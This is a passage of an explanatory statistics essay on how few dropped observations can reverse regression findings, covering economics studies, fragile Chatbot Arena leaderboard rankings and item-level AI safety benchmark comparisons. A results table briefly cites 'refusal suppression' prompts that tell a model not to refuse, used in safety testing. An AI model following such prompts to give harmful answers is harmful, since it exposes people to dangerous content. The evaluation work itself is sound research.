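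4. Calculate the probability of a maximum at least as large as δ. For the Gumbel this is 1 − exp(−exp(−(δ − a)/b)).

A small p-value means that the influence is excessive, in the sense that sampling variation alone would rarely produce it.

Konrad and Kuschnig tested the theory on 1,000 simulated data sets for each combination of normal and heavy-tailed variables. They estimated 1/ξ, which should be 0 for the Gumbel and 0.2 for their heavy-tailed cases. When both variables were normal, the average estimate was 0.14 with 20 points, 0.04 with 100 and 0.01 with 1,000. When both had heavy tails, it was 0.33, 0.21 and 0.21 for the same sample sizes. Convergence was slowest when only x had heavy tails, with an estimate of 0.16 even at 1,000 points.

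They describe the test as deliberately conservative. However, their estimates of the scale b are slightly too low in small samples, which makes p-values too small. The theory also assumes that x and the residuals are independent and covers only linear regression.

### Rugged terrain and the Seychelles

Their main application is a study by Nathan Nunn and Diego Puga, who found that rugged terrain goes with lower incomes in most of the world but not in Africa. In a regression on 170 countries, the coefficient for the African difference is 0.321, with a t-value of 2.53. Kuschnig and colleagues had found by greedy search that removing two countries, the Seychelles and Lesotho, makes this coefficient insignificant. Removing five reverses its sign, and removing eleven makes the reversed effect significant. Kuschnig and colleagues doubted that the Seychelles belonged in the argument, because Nunn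 and Puga attribute the African difference to the slave trades, and the islands had no settlers until the 1770s.

| Countries removed | Influence | Location a | Scale b | Published p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seychelles | 0.077 | 0.020 | 0.004 | below 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Seychelles and Lesotho | 0.046 | 0.036 | 0.007 | 0.216 |
| Seychelles and Rwanda | 0.070 | 0.028 | 0.006 | 0.001 |
| Seychelles and Eswatini | 0.091 | 0.027 | 0.006 | below 10⁻¹⁶ |
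| Seychelles and Comoros | 0.061 | 0.028 | 0.006 | 0.004 |

For the Seychelles and Lesotho, (0.046 − 0.036)/0.007 is 1.43, and the Gumbel formula gives 0.21, consistent with the published value. It gives about 6 × 10⁻⁷ for the Seychelles alone and about 2 × 10⁻⁵ for the Seychelles and Eswatini. The published values for these two sets are below 10⁻¹⁶, so they don't follow from the published parameters, but the influence is excessive either way.

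The test supports the suspicion about the Seychelles, but Konrad and Kuschnig go further and conclude that it decisively resolves the controversy. The largest shift in the table is 0.091, which would leave most of the 0.321 in place, and they did not test the five countries whose removal reverses the sign. The Seychelles and Lesotho, the pair that greedy search chose to end significance, are also the only pair whose influence is ordinary.

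### Sign flips that are ordinary, and excessive influence without a flip

The other applications separate the two questions even more clearly:

| Data | Points removed | Coefficient before and after | Sign reversed? | Excessive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law School | 77 of 20,800 | −0.041 to 0.112 | yes | no |
| Law School | 17 of 20,800 | −0.041 to −0.022 | no | yes (p = 0.019) |
| Adult Income | 325 of 32,561 | 0.062 to 0.021 | no | no |
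| Boston house prices | 6 of 506 | −0.108 to −0.035 | no | yes (p = 0.001) |
| Sparrows | 1 of 1,295 | 0.011 to 0.219 | no | yes (p < 0.001) |

In the Law School data, removing 77 records (0.4%) turns a significant negative coefficient into a significant positive one, yet the test shows nothing unusual. This is partly because the coefficient is for an indicator of a racial category with only 378 members. Seventy-seven records amount to a fifth of that group, so the 0.4% figure makes the result look more fragile than it is.

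The sparrow with excessive influence has an extreme head length and an extreme tarsus (lower leg) length. Both would be close to average if the two numbers were swapped, so somebody may have entered them in the wrong columns. The Boston crime rate has a heavy tail, so Konrad and Kuschnig used the Fréchet distribution, which allows for more influence by chance, but the influence of the six tracts was still excessive.

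They recommend investigating an excessive set rather than deleting it automatically, since it may reflect a real difference between groups. If the conclusion depends on the set, they recommend reporting results with and without it.

### How many removals clean data can withstand

Azar and colleagues ask what to expect when the observations are independent draws from one distribution with light tails. They prove that removing any k of n points then changes a given least-squares coefficient, with high probability, by at most a constant times

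(k/n) × log(en/k)

where e is 2.718. The change therefore goes to zero as n grows, provided that k becomes a vanishing share of n. This holds for the worst possible choice of points and even if the true relationship is not a straight line. If k is also well below √(np)/log n, where p is the number of coefficients, the damage is no larger than the ordinary estimation error.

If k is a fixed share of n, the change does not go to zero. Azar and colleagues prove this for normally distributed explanatory variables, with a formula for how far an adversary can move the coefficient at least. For normal errors and 10,000 points, it implies roughly these counts:

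| Distance of the estimate from zero | Removals that are enough to reverse the sign |
|---|---|
| 1 standard error | 20 (0.2%) |
| 2 standard errors | 40 (0.4%) |
| 4 standard errors | 100 (1%) |

The signal-to-noise analysis by Broderick and colleagues pointed the same way, but it relied on AMIP's approximation, whereas this proof concerns the actual change.

A count far below such a benchmark needs another explanation. Azar and colleagues name three candidates: heavy tails, dependent observations, and explanatory variables that nearly duplicate each other. They find heavy tails in the Mexican cash-payment data. In one group of non-poor households, average consumption was 226 pesos with a standard deviation of 273, but the 21 households whose removal reverses the sign averaged 2,670. In the Nightlights study, the removed rows came mostly from a few countries and from the earliest and latest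 years, so they were correlated. By contrast, in light-tailed data on 442 diabetes patients, the effect of removing up to 44 patients grew at about the rate the theory predicts.

### A reference distribution for a pass/fail count

Pass/fail scores cannot have heavy tails, so the test for excessive influence has little to detect in them. In the 200-item comparison, every item on which only B was unsafe has the same influence. The largest possible effect of removing 13 items is therefore the same for any 200-item benchmark with this gap, as long as it has 13 such items.

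The count still varies by chance. If an evaluator drew another 200 items from the same population, the gap between the models would have a standard deviation of about 5 items, and so would the count. A count of 13 on one benchmark is therefore compatible with a count of about 3 to 23 on another drawn the same way.

Evaluators can also compare the count with what two equally safe models would produce by chance. If two such models disagree on 28 items, the count averages about 5 and is at least 13 in 3.6% of cases, which is the p-value of the sign test. Equally safe models are more likely to pass a fixed threshold when they disagree on more items. Suppose a laboratory accepts a safety ranking only if at least 10 items must be dropped to reverse it. Two equally safe models would pass about 1% of the time if they disagreed on 14 items, 9% if they disagreed on 28, and 21% if they disagreed on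 52. These percentages assume that the disagreements are independent.

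## Language model leaderboards under removal of votes

The best-known leaderboards for language models rank them by people's votes, not by pass/fail scores. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, used AMIP to find out how few votes decide who comes first. (Jenny Huang also led the comparison of AMIP with greedy search described earlier.)

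Huang and colleagues' main example is Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena. A user types any prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the user votes for one or declares a tie (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024). The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. The public data set that Huang and colleagues analysed has 57,477 votes on 64 models.

### The Bradley–Terry model

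Chatbot Arena turns votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each language model i a score θ_i and assumes that

probability that i beats j = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − θ_j))

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A model that leads by 1 point has a 73% chance, and a model that leads by 2 has an 88% chance. Only differences between scores matter, so the analyst can fix one model's score at zero.

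The scores are the coefficients of a logistic regression in which each vote is a row with +1 in the column of one model, −1 in the column of its opponent and 0 everywhere else. If the analyst fixes model j's score at zero, the coefficient of model i equals θ_i − θ_j, so model i ranks above model j when this coefficient is positive. Reversing their order means flipping its sign, and the measure here is the number of votes that must be removed to do that. To handle ties, Chatbot Arena counts each win or loss twice, and each tie as one win and one loss.

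With only two models, the count works as it did for matched pairs, but with more models, votes comparing either of the two with other models also matter. This is because, as *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) explains, if A beats B and B beats C, the regression places A above C even if A and C never meet.

Suppose A and B have never been compared directly, but each has been compared with C 100 times. A won 90 of those votes and B won 89. Their scores relative to C are log(90/10) = 2.197 and log(89/11) = 2.091, so A ranks higher. Deleting two of B's losses raises its score to log(89/9) = 2.292 and puts B ahead. Reversing the ranking by deleting A's wins instead would take ten deletions. The regression gives A a high probability of beating C, so deleting one of A's wins changes the scores much less than deleting an upset.

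The influence scores show the same thing. For vote n they are

(XᵀVX)⁻¹ x_n (y_n − p_n)

where x_n is the vote's row in the table X, y_n is 1 or 0 for the result, p_n is the fitted probability of a 1, and V holds the values p(1 − p) for all votes. The last factor is about 0.9 in size for one of B's losses and 0.1 for one of A's wins. (The logistic formula in the paper's appendix has an extra p_n(1 − p_n), apparently by mistake, since it does not follow from the general formula printed before it.)

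### From a whole ranking to one pair

The top-k set consists of the k highest-ranked models. It changes only if some model inside it falls below some model outside it, so Huang and colleagues can check one pair at a time:

1. Fit the scores to all the votes and list every pair with one model in the top k and one outside. For first place among 64 models there are 63 such pairs.
2. Start with the pair whose scores are closest.
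3. For every vote, subtract its influence score for the lower model from its influence score for the higher one.
4. Sort these differences and pick the votes that do most to keep the higher model ahead, up to a chosen share of the data. They may be votes between any two models.
5. Delete them and refit. If the pair has changed places, stop; otherwise go on to the next pair.

Checking first place and the top five on about 50,000 votes took under three minutes on a personal computer.

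The refit makes every reported flip certain, and it confirmed the flip in all nine data sets that Huang and colleagues tested. They acknowledge that a ranking that survives the search may still be fragile because of masking. They did not try greedy search because they only needed to show that small sets exist, so their counts are upper bounds without matching certificates.

Two such bounds can differ widely. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) ran a similar influence-based search on seven of the nine data sets. On three of them, they needed the same number of deletions as Huang and colleagues, but on Chatbot Arena they needed 5 instead of 2, and on Webdev Arena 179 instead of 18. Some of the difference may come from how each team handled ties.

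An analyst could exhaustively check the effect of removing very small sets of votes. The Bradley–Terry model ignores the content of prompts, so votes with the same pair of models and the same result are interchangeable. Sixty-four models form 2,016 pairs, each with three possible results, so the analyst would need at most 6,048 refits to determine whether removing a single vote changes which model ranks first on Chatbot Arena.

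### How many votes decide first place

The table gives the number of removals that Huang and colleagues found sufficient to change the leader. Search Arena covers models that search the web, Webdev Arena covers web page programming, and Vision Arena covers questions about images. MT-bench has 80 carefully written questions, each with a follow-up, and its human judges were mostly graduate students. The two sports data sets are included for comparison.

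| Data | Votes or matches | Removals that change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human judges | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball, 50 teams | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.094% |
| Webdev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, AI judge | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% |
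| Tennis, 10 players | 278 | 6 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

Other positions on Chatbot Arena are also fragile. It takes 29 deleted votes to change the top three, 3 to change the top five, and only one to change the top ten or the top twenty. Every deleted vote involved at least one of the two models that changed places.

The number of deletions needed to change the leader also depends on how ties are handled. In the first version of their study, from August 2025, Huang and colleagues discarded all ties, which left 39,716 Chatbot Arena votes, and needed 9 deletions. In the 2026 revision, they included ties and needed 2.

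In slides for a conference talk, Huang and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a finding is questionable if removing less than 1% of the data changes it. Six of the nine rankings fail that test, but the rule is strict for large data sets. Removing 1% of 57,477 votes could reverse a lead of about six standard errors, according to the earlier calculation for normally distributed influence scores.

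The lead on Chatbot Arena was much smaller than that. Huang and colleagues also deleted a random 1% of the votes, 100 times over. The leader never changed in eight of the data sets, but on Chatbot Arena it changed in 23 of the 100 trials. When they deleted 0.1%, it changed in 3% of trials. Deleting a random 1% of the data typically moves an estimate by a tenth of its standard error, and deleting 0.1% by about a thirtieth, so both results imply a lead of about 0.07 standard errors. The votes did not establish which of the top two models was better, much as the Mexican loan trial did not establish the sign of its effect.

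### The two votes

One of the two decisive prompts asked how to make Python classes that other people can install with pip, a standard installation tool. The other asked for challenging C++ projects to put on a student's CV. GPT-4-0125-preview lost the first vote to Vicuna-13B and the second to StripedHyena-Nous-7B, two much smaller models that ranked far below it. The appendix reprints the answers. Vicuna's breaks off in the middle, and StripedHyena's lists mostly general AI and app projects with no particular connection to C++.

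Huang and colleagues are inconsistent about which model originally led and which one lost these votes. In most passages of the 2026 revision, GPT-4-0125-preview starts in first place and GPT-4-1106-preview replaces it, and The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* repeats that order. In other passages, GPT-4-1106-preview starts first. If the appendix labels the answers correctly, GPT-4-0125-preview lost the votes and must have moved up from second place to replace GPT-4-1106-preview, because deleting a model's losses in a Bradley–Terry regression can only raise it relative to every other model.

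Both votes look like mistakes. Huang and colleagues had a newer model, GPT-5.1, rate how easily a user could tell the answers apart, on a scale where 5 means one is clearly better. It gave ratings of 4.5 and 5, and picked GPT-4's answer both times. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, suggested in a February 2026 MIT News report, *Study*, that such users may have misclicked, not paid attention or not known which answer was better.

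But the search tends to select upsets, so it would turn up odd-looking votes even if careless voting had affected all models equally. An evaluator cleaning the data would have to look for mistakes in every model's record, not only in one model's losses. In the example with A, B and C, deleting two of B's losses puts B ahead, but deleting two losses from each model leaves A ahead, since A then has 90 wins and 8 losses and B has 89 wins and 9 losses.

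Not all influential votes look like errors. In the 2025 version, five votes in which Qwen1.5-72B-chat had beaten GPT-4-1106-preview decided a place in the top five. Huang and colleagues found the two models' answers similar in content. For example, both began with the same sentence when asked whether one can give a transformer custom embeddings.

### Rankings that allow for uncertainty

Chiang and colleagues did not intend readers to rely on the scores alone. They also calculate a confidence interval for each score and define an approximate rank:

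rank of a model = 1 + the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own

Models with overlapping intervals can therefore share first place. The two GPT-4 versions would have shared it on Chatbot Arena, where one led the other by 0.07 standard errors.

Huang and colleagues repeated their check on ranks of this kind, using bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the votes with replacement and refitting the scores. They counted the removals that add a model to the group in first place or take one out of it.

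| Data | Removals that change the leader | Removals that change the group in first place |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human judges | 2 | 29 (0.05%) |
| Search Arena | 61 | 25 (0.10%) |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 9 | 75 (0.15%) |
| Vision Arena | 28 | 125 (0.42%) |
| Webdev Arena | 18 | 160 (1.5%) |
| MT-bench, AI judge | 40 | 40 (1.7%) |
| MT-bench, human judges | 92 | 92 (2.7%) |

(The paper gives 4% for MT-bench with an AI judge, but 40 out of 2,400 is 1.7%.)

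Allowing for uncertainty raises most of the counts, including Chatbot Arena's, which rises from 2 to 29. The count for Search Arena falls because the second column counts a smaller change in the ranking. On Search Arena, Vision Arena and Chatbot Arena with human judges, another model joined the group in first place, which does not require any model to overtake the leader.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues use a stricter standard, counting a reversal only if the lower-ranked model's whole interval ends up above the other model's. This takes on average 13 times as many changes as reversing the scores alone, though in several of their data sets, changes to at most 5% of the votes are still enough. The stricter standard measures how many votes separate the published ranking from a significant result in the opposite direction, which is closer to what a reader would want to know.

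### Why MT-bench is harder to overturn

Huang and colleagues think MT-bench is probably more robust because of its expert annotators and carefully constructed prompts. A simpler explanation is that its leader was further ahead. In the 2025 version, excluding ties, the leader won 63% of its votes against the runner-up on MT-bench and 55% on Chatbot Arena. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports MT-bench scores of 8.99 for GPT-4 and 7.94 for GPT-3.5. The top two models on Chatbot Arena were both versions of GPT-4.

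Several of the study's results support this explanation. When Huang and colleagues removed all of the runner-up's matches from Chatbot Arena, the number of votes needed to change the leader rose from 2 to 38. Removing the models in second to fifth place raised it to 63, although the voters were still ordinary users typing their own prompts. Tennis matches have no annotators or prompts, yet the tennis ranking is almost as robust as MT-bench. When an AI judge replaces the humans on both platforms, changing the leader on MT-bench still requires removing about 90 times as large a share of the data as on Chatbot Arena, so expert annotators cannot be the main reason for MT-bench's robustness.

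Wider gaps between models are only part of the explanation. Sixty-three votes are still only 0.1% of the votes in Chatbot Arena. On MT-bench, with an AI judge and no ties, the leader won just 52% of its votes against the runner-up, but changing the leader required removing 27 votes, or 1.2%.

Part of the remaining difference comes from the number of competitors. The average model on Chatbot Arena takes part in 2/64 of the votes, about 3%, while the average player in the tennis data takes part in 20% of the matches. Deleting a tenth of an average competitor's record therefore removes 0.3% of the Chatbot Arena votes but 2% of the tennis matches. MT-bench also compares only a handful of models, which makes its percentages look more reassuring than Chatbot Arena's.

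Good questions and expert judges may still help by making differences between models easier to see, as Huang and colleagues also suggest. To test that, someone would have to give both GPT-4 versions the MT-bench questions and have experts compare the answers.

Neither human votes nor an AI judge's votes give consistently more fragile rankings. On Chatbot Arena, changing first place takes 2 removals with human votes and 9 with the AI judge's, and changing the top five takes 3 and 9. Changing the top three, however, takes 29 removals with human votes and 24 with the AI judge's. On MT-bench, the AI judge's ranking is more fragile. These results don't show which kind of judge is more accurate.

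### The operators' position

Neither MIT News nor The Decoder reports a reply to the study from Arena's operators. According to The Decoder, they objected to *The Leaderboard Illusion* in 2025, but that dispute was about large companies privately testing many variants and publishing only the best.

In their 2024 paper, Chiang and colleagues report that the crowd's votes agree well with experts' votes, and they deliberately collect more votes on pairs of models that are hard to separate. More votes would help to establish which of two nearly equal models is better but, as in the economic studies, would not necessarily raise the share of votes that must be removed to reverse their order.

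### Votes are not test items

These numbers do not apply directly to a safety benchmark, where deleting an item removes every model's score on that item. In Chatbot Arena, users write their own prompts, so there is no fixed list of questions that every model answers, and deleting a vote removes only one comparison between two models.

The votes also measure which answer people prefer, not which is safer. A user who asks for something dangerous may well vote for the model that complies. The same regression would work for safety if judges voted for the less harmful of two answers, but Huang and colleagues did not test such data.

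MT-bench has a fixed set of questions, with about 42 human votes on each. Dropping the 92 votes is not equivalent to dropping two or three questions, because those votes all push the ranking in the same direction, while dropping a question would also remove votes that push it the other way. To find how many questions must be dropped to change first place, an analyst would have to give all the votes on a question a single weight and run the search again.

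## Applying the check to item-level safety results

Every model answers the same fixed list of prompts on a safety benchmark, so the natural item to remove is a whole prompt rather than a single score or vote. Dropping a prompt deletes every model's answers to it, including those from repeated runs, and every judge's verdict on those answers. An evaluator who found a prompt ambiguous or mislabelled would also remove all of these, because the fault affects every score on that prompt.

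With whole items as the unit, sorting gives the exact count for more regressions than the two-model comparison of single pass/fail scores.

### Two models with several scores per item

When each model answers each prompt several times, or several judges mark each answer, the analyst averages each model's scores on item i and subtracts A's average from B's to get a difference d_i. If every item has the same number of scores, least squares with item fixed effects estimates the model-comparison coefficient as the average of the d_i. Dropping one item doesn't change the other items' differences, so sorting the d_i gives the exact number of items that must be dropped to reverse the comparison, as it does for single graded scores.

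Sorting still works if some runs failed. If item i has a_i scores for A and b_i for B, the regression gives it the weight

w_i = a_i × b_i / (a_i + b_i)

This depends only on the item's own scores, so the analyst sorts by w_i × d_i instead. The regression can also include a coefficient for each judge's strictness, provided every judge marked every answer.

Repeated runs can change the count a lot. In the 200-item comparison, only B was unsafe on 20 items and only A on 8, and the count was 13. Suppose instead that B is unsafe in half of its runs and A in none on 40 items, with the reverse pattern on 16. The differences still add up to 12, but each removal now lowers the sum by only 0.5, so reversing the result takes 25 items. When scores lie between 0 and 1, no item's difference can exceed 1, so the count is always larger than the sum of the differences. The gap alone therefore gives a certified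 lower bound on the count.

Mixed items like these are common, and they cannot be identified from a single run. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, compared two small OpenAI models on the 80 opening questions of MT-bench. In one run, the first model was preferred on 41 questions. Repeated runs showed that a judge would prefer it more than 75% of the time on only about 23 questions, and would prefer the second model that often on about 20.

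### A slope across many models

Evaluators also ask whether more capable models are less safe. With item fixed effects, the regression is

score of model m on item i = constant for item i + γ × capability of m + remainder

where the capability figure c_m comes from some other test. Fitting a line to item i alone gives the item-level slope

γ_i = Σ (c_m − c̄) × y_mi / Σ (c_m − c̄)²

where y_mi is 1 if model m was unsafe on item i, c̄ is the average capability, and the sums run over models. If every model took every item, the denominator is the same for all items and the estimate of γ is the plain average of the γ_i. Sorting the item-level slopes then gives the exact count.

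For example, four models with capabilities of 1, 2, 3 and 4 answer 100 items:

| Models that were unsafe | Items | Item-level slope |
|---|---|---|
| The two most capable | 12 | 0.4 |
| Only the most capable | 10 | 0.3 |
| Only the least capable | 15 | −0.3 |
| The two least capable | 5 | −0.4 |
| None | 58 | 0 |

The slopes add up to 1.3, so the unsafe-response rate rises by 1.3 percentage points with each step in capability. Removing three items from the top row leaves a sum of 0.1, and removing a fourth makes it negative, so four items must be dropped to reverse the trend. The analyst should also check the effect of dropping models, because removing only the most capable one changes the slope from 0.013 to −0.04.

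Sorting still works in this regression when answers are missing, because the analyst can weight each item by the spread of capability among the models that answered it. With missing answers, sorting fails once the regression also controls for another property of the models, such as their size, because removing an item then changes how the control adjusts capability on all the others. With complete data, the adjustment is the same on every item. Gaps occur in practice. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested 192 models on eight safety benchmarks, but only 169 had complete responses and only 134 had a valid verdict on every item.

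### When sorting gives the wrong answer

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether B's disadvantage grows as prompts get harder to answer safely. The natural regression has one row per item, with the paired difference as the outcome and the item's difficulty as the explanatory variable. Here are ten items, two of them far harder than the rest:

| Items | Difficulty | Unsafe model | Paired difference | Product used for sorting |
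|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | only B | 1 | 5.32 |
| 1 | 1 | only A | −1 | 1.82 |
| 2 | 0 | neither | 0 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 1 | neither | 0 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0 | only B | 1 | −1.68 |

The average difficulty is 2.4 and the average difference is 0.3. For each item, we multiply its distance from the average difficulty by its distance from the average difference. These products add up to 11.8, so the slope is positive (0.081), and B seems to do worse on harder prompts.

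Sorting by product gives a count of 3 items, because the sum is still positive (1.16) after the two hardest are removed. The true count is 2. Removing those two items lowers the average difficulty from 2.4 to 0.5, which changes every other product, and the refitted slope is −0.75. Sorting gives the wrong count because it uses the averages from before the removal.

The search methods do even worse here. The positive influence scores sum to only 0.029, so AMIP finds no set. Greedy search first removes the item on which only A was unsafe, because deleting it has the largest single effect, and then removes all five items on which neither model was unsafe. The four remaining items all have a difference of 1, so the slope is zero and no further deletion can make it negative. With ten items, an analyst can try all 45 pairs.

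Such extreme difficulties can arise when analysts estimate difficulty from models' answers. Item response theory, a set of methods from educational testing, gives each item a difficulty and each model an ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues explain that if an item is too hard or too easy to separate the models, its estimated difficulty drifts towards plus or minus infinity. They add a prior, which pulls extreme estimates towards ordinary values. An analyst who uses difficulties estimated without such a prior could accidentally create a few high-leverage items.

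### Searching by item and converting certificates

When sorting isn't exact, the analyst can proceed as follows:

1. Fit the regression to the table of single scores and compute each score's influence score.
2. Add up the influence scores within each item.
3. Sort the items by these sums, drop them from the top and refit after each removal.
4. Run a greedy search as well, dropping one whole item at a time. The smallest set that reverses the sign in either search is an upper bound on the count.
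5. Look for a certificate that rules out smaller sets.

A certificate for dropping single scores also gives a bound for dropping whole items. If dropping up to k scores cannot reverse the sign, and each item has at most m scores, then dropping up to k/m items (rounded down) cannot reverse it either, because those items contain at most k scores in total. This bound can be far below the number of items that can actually be dropped without a reversal. Without item fixed effects, reversing the 200-item comparison takes 14 single scores, so a perfect certificate would cover 13. With two scores per item, that certificate rules out a reversal from dropping up to 6 items, although in fact dropping any 12 items would not reverse the sign. If two models answer each prompt five times and three judges mark every answer, each item has 30 scores, so a certificate covering 29 scores cannot rule out a reversal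 from dropping one item.

It is better to reduce the data to one row per item before looking for a certificate, because a method such as ACRE then certifies a number of items directly. The regression on difficulty already has this form, with one paired difference per row. For many models with complete data, the item-level slope can replace the paired difference.

Upper bounds don't convert in the same way. Without item fixed effects, an analyst can lower B's unsafe rate by deleting B's scores on items that both models failed. Dropping those items for both models would also delete A's failures and leave the difference between their failure totals unchanged. The analyst therefore has to refit with the items removed for both models to find out whether the sign reverses.

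### Logistic regression

There is no general certificate for logistic regression, but the count for two models on shared pass/fail items needs none. With item constant α, the odds that A responds unsafely are e^α and the odds that B does are e^(α+β). If exactly one of them is unsafe, the probability that it is B is

e^(α+β) / (e^(α+β) + e^α) = e^β / (1 + e^β)

The item constant cancels. Conditional logistic regression, the standard version for matched pairs, uses only the items on which A and B disagree. With 20 disagreements against B and 8 against A, the value of β that makes the data most probable is log(20/8), or 0.92. As with least squares, this estimate is positive whenever more disagreements count against B than against A, so reversing its sign still requires dropping 13 items.

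Some analysts estimate a constant for every item along with β. On an item with one unsafe response, the two fitted probabilities must add up to one, so the constant must be −β/2. This makes the estimate of β exactly twice as large, at 1.83, but doesn't change its sign or the count.

The result extends to the slope across models. The conditional log-likelihood has a single peak, so the estimate of γ is positive if the curve is rising at γ = 0. The derivative there is the sum of (c_m − c̄) × y_mi over all models and items, which also determines the sign of the least-squares slope. In the capability example, four is therefore also the exact number of items that must be dropped to reverse the sign under logistic regression. For logistic models with further coefficients shared between items, only the search and the refit are available.

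If one kind of disagreement never occurs, the logistic estimate has no finite value. Suppose there are 12 items on which only B was unsafe and none on which only A was. Any increase in β then makes the data more probable, so the software keeps increasing β until it stops and reports a large estimate with an enormous standard error. AMIP cannot start from such a fit, because the fitted probabilities approach 1 and the residuals approach 0. No number of dropped items would reverse the comparison either, because there are no items on which B was safe and A was not.

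Something similar happens with real safety results. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench*, a public table of 81 models' results on 400 harmful requests, includes one model with the same result on every item, so its estimated ability is unbounded. A prior on β would make the estimate finite. If the prior is symmetric around zero, it cannot change the sign, because it does not change the curve's slope at zero. A prior centred elsewhere could determine the sign by itself.

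### What the count adds to a p-value

The next three comparisons all have a net difference of 12 items, so removing 12 items produces a tie in each.

| Only B unsafe / only A unsafe | Exact p-value | Probability that B is less safe | Removals that reverse the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 / 0 | 0.0005 | 99.99% | none possible |
| 20 / 8 | 0.036 | 98.8% | 13 |
| 60 / 48 | 0.29 | 87% | 13 |

The third column comes from a simple Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every possible share of disagreements against B as equally likely.

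Unlike the count, the p-value also depends on the total number of disagreements. The difference divided by its standard error is roughly

(k_sign − 1) / √(number of disagreements)

which is 2.3 for 20 to 8 and 1.2 for 60 to 48. An evaluator who publishes both kinds of disagreement therefore lets readers work out the count and the p-value. *SafeStart* (2026) does this for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks called experts and use only some of them for each piece of text. Operators can save computation by using fewer experts. The published percentages imply 472 harmful prompts, and the original model uses eight experts.

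| Experts in use | Prompts | Newly unsafe / newly safe | Exact p-value | k_sign (items) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | plain | 8 / 2 | 0.11 | 7 |
| 6 | with refusal suppression | 4 / 24 | 0.0002 | 21 |
| 2 | plain | 147 / 4 | 1.5 × 10⁻³⁸ | 144 |

Refusal suppression means telling the model not to refuse. A split of 8 to 2 could easily occur if using four experts made no difference to safety, so having to drop 7 prompts to reverse the comparison is not strong evidence of a difference, even if only two or three prompts are known to be faulty. Rerunning the original model on the plain prompts changed one verdict in each direction.

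Collecting more items strengthens the evidence but doesn't raise the share that must go. In the next table, the rates of both kinds of disagreement stay the same while the benchmark grows:

| Items | Only B unsafe / only A unsafe | k_sign (items) | Sign-flip share | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 / 2 | 4 | 8.0% | 0.45 |
| 200 | 20 / 8 | 13 | 6.5% | 0.036 |
| 2,000 | 200 / 80 | 121 | 6.05% | below 10⁻¹¹ |

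The share of items that must be dropped to reverse the comparison equals the observed gap plus one item's worth, so it approaches the true gap, here 6%, as the number of independently drawn items grows. On a large pass/fail benchmark, this share is just an estimate of the effect's size, and presenting it as a separate test of reliability would be misleading.

An evaluator still needs an interval or a p-value to say whether the gap would hold on new items. The usual interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which justifies treating an average as normally distributed, but it is unreliable on small benchmarks. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested it on simulated benchmarks with known true rates. For one model on 100 independent questions, the nominal 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The interval also shrinks to zero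 width when a model passes every question, which can realistically happen on a safety benchmark.

Bowyer and colleagues found that when two models are compared on the same questions, every non-Bayesian interval method they tried fell well short of its stated coverage on small benchmarks. They recommend a Bayesian interval that accounts for the pairing. The number of items that must be dropped to reverse the comparison avoids this problem, but only because it isn't an estimate of how the models would compare on new questions.

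Reviewers can compare the count with the number of items they doubt. In a regression with more structure, the search also identifies particular items to read, such as the two hardest prompts in the difficulty example.

### Rewording the judge's instructions

Safety comparisons can go wrong for reasons other than faulty prompts. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) kept the prompts and the models' answers fixed and changed only the judge's instructions. Six models each answered the 400 HarmBench requests once. Claude Sonnet 4-6, one of the six, then judged every answer under 12 sets of instructions. All 12 sets used the same definition of harm but differed in wording, in whether the judge assessed an answer claim by claim or as a whole, and in whether they cast the judge as an expert.

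DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, a difference of 24.2 points. Rewording with the structure and framing fixed changed the rate by up to 20.1 points.

Multiplying the gap between two models' published rates by 400 items and adding one estimates how many items must be dropped to reverse their order under each set of instructions. The next table shows the seven pairs with the least stable order. Zhang resampled the 400 items 1,000 times, and the reversal rate is the share of resamples in which the pair's order differed between at least two of the 12 sets of instructions.

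| Pair | Safer model under the 12 instructions | Estimated k_sign (items) | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5, Sonnet 4-6 | Sonnet 9, GLM 2, tie 1 | up to 30 for Sonnet, up to 8 for GLM | 83.6% |
| Kimi K2.5, Sonnet 4-6 | Kimi 11, Sonnet 1 | up to 27 for Kimi, 3 for Sonnet | 67.9% |
| GPT-4.1, Kimi K2.5 | GPT 11, tie 1 | up to 51 | 55.8% |
| GPT-4.1, MiniMax M2 | MiniMax 11, tie 1 | up to 21 | 51.5% |
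| Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2 | MiniMax 12 | 6 to 70 | 16.5% |
| GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4-6 | GPT 12 | 7 to 68 | 11.7% |
| GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 | Kimi 12 | 13 to 49 | 11.1% |

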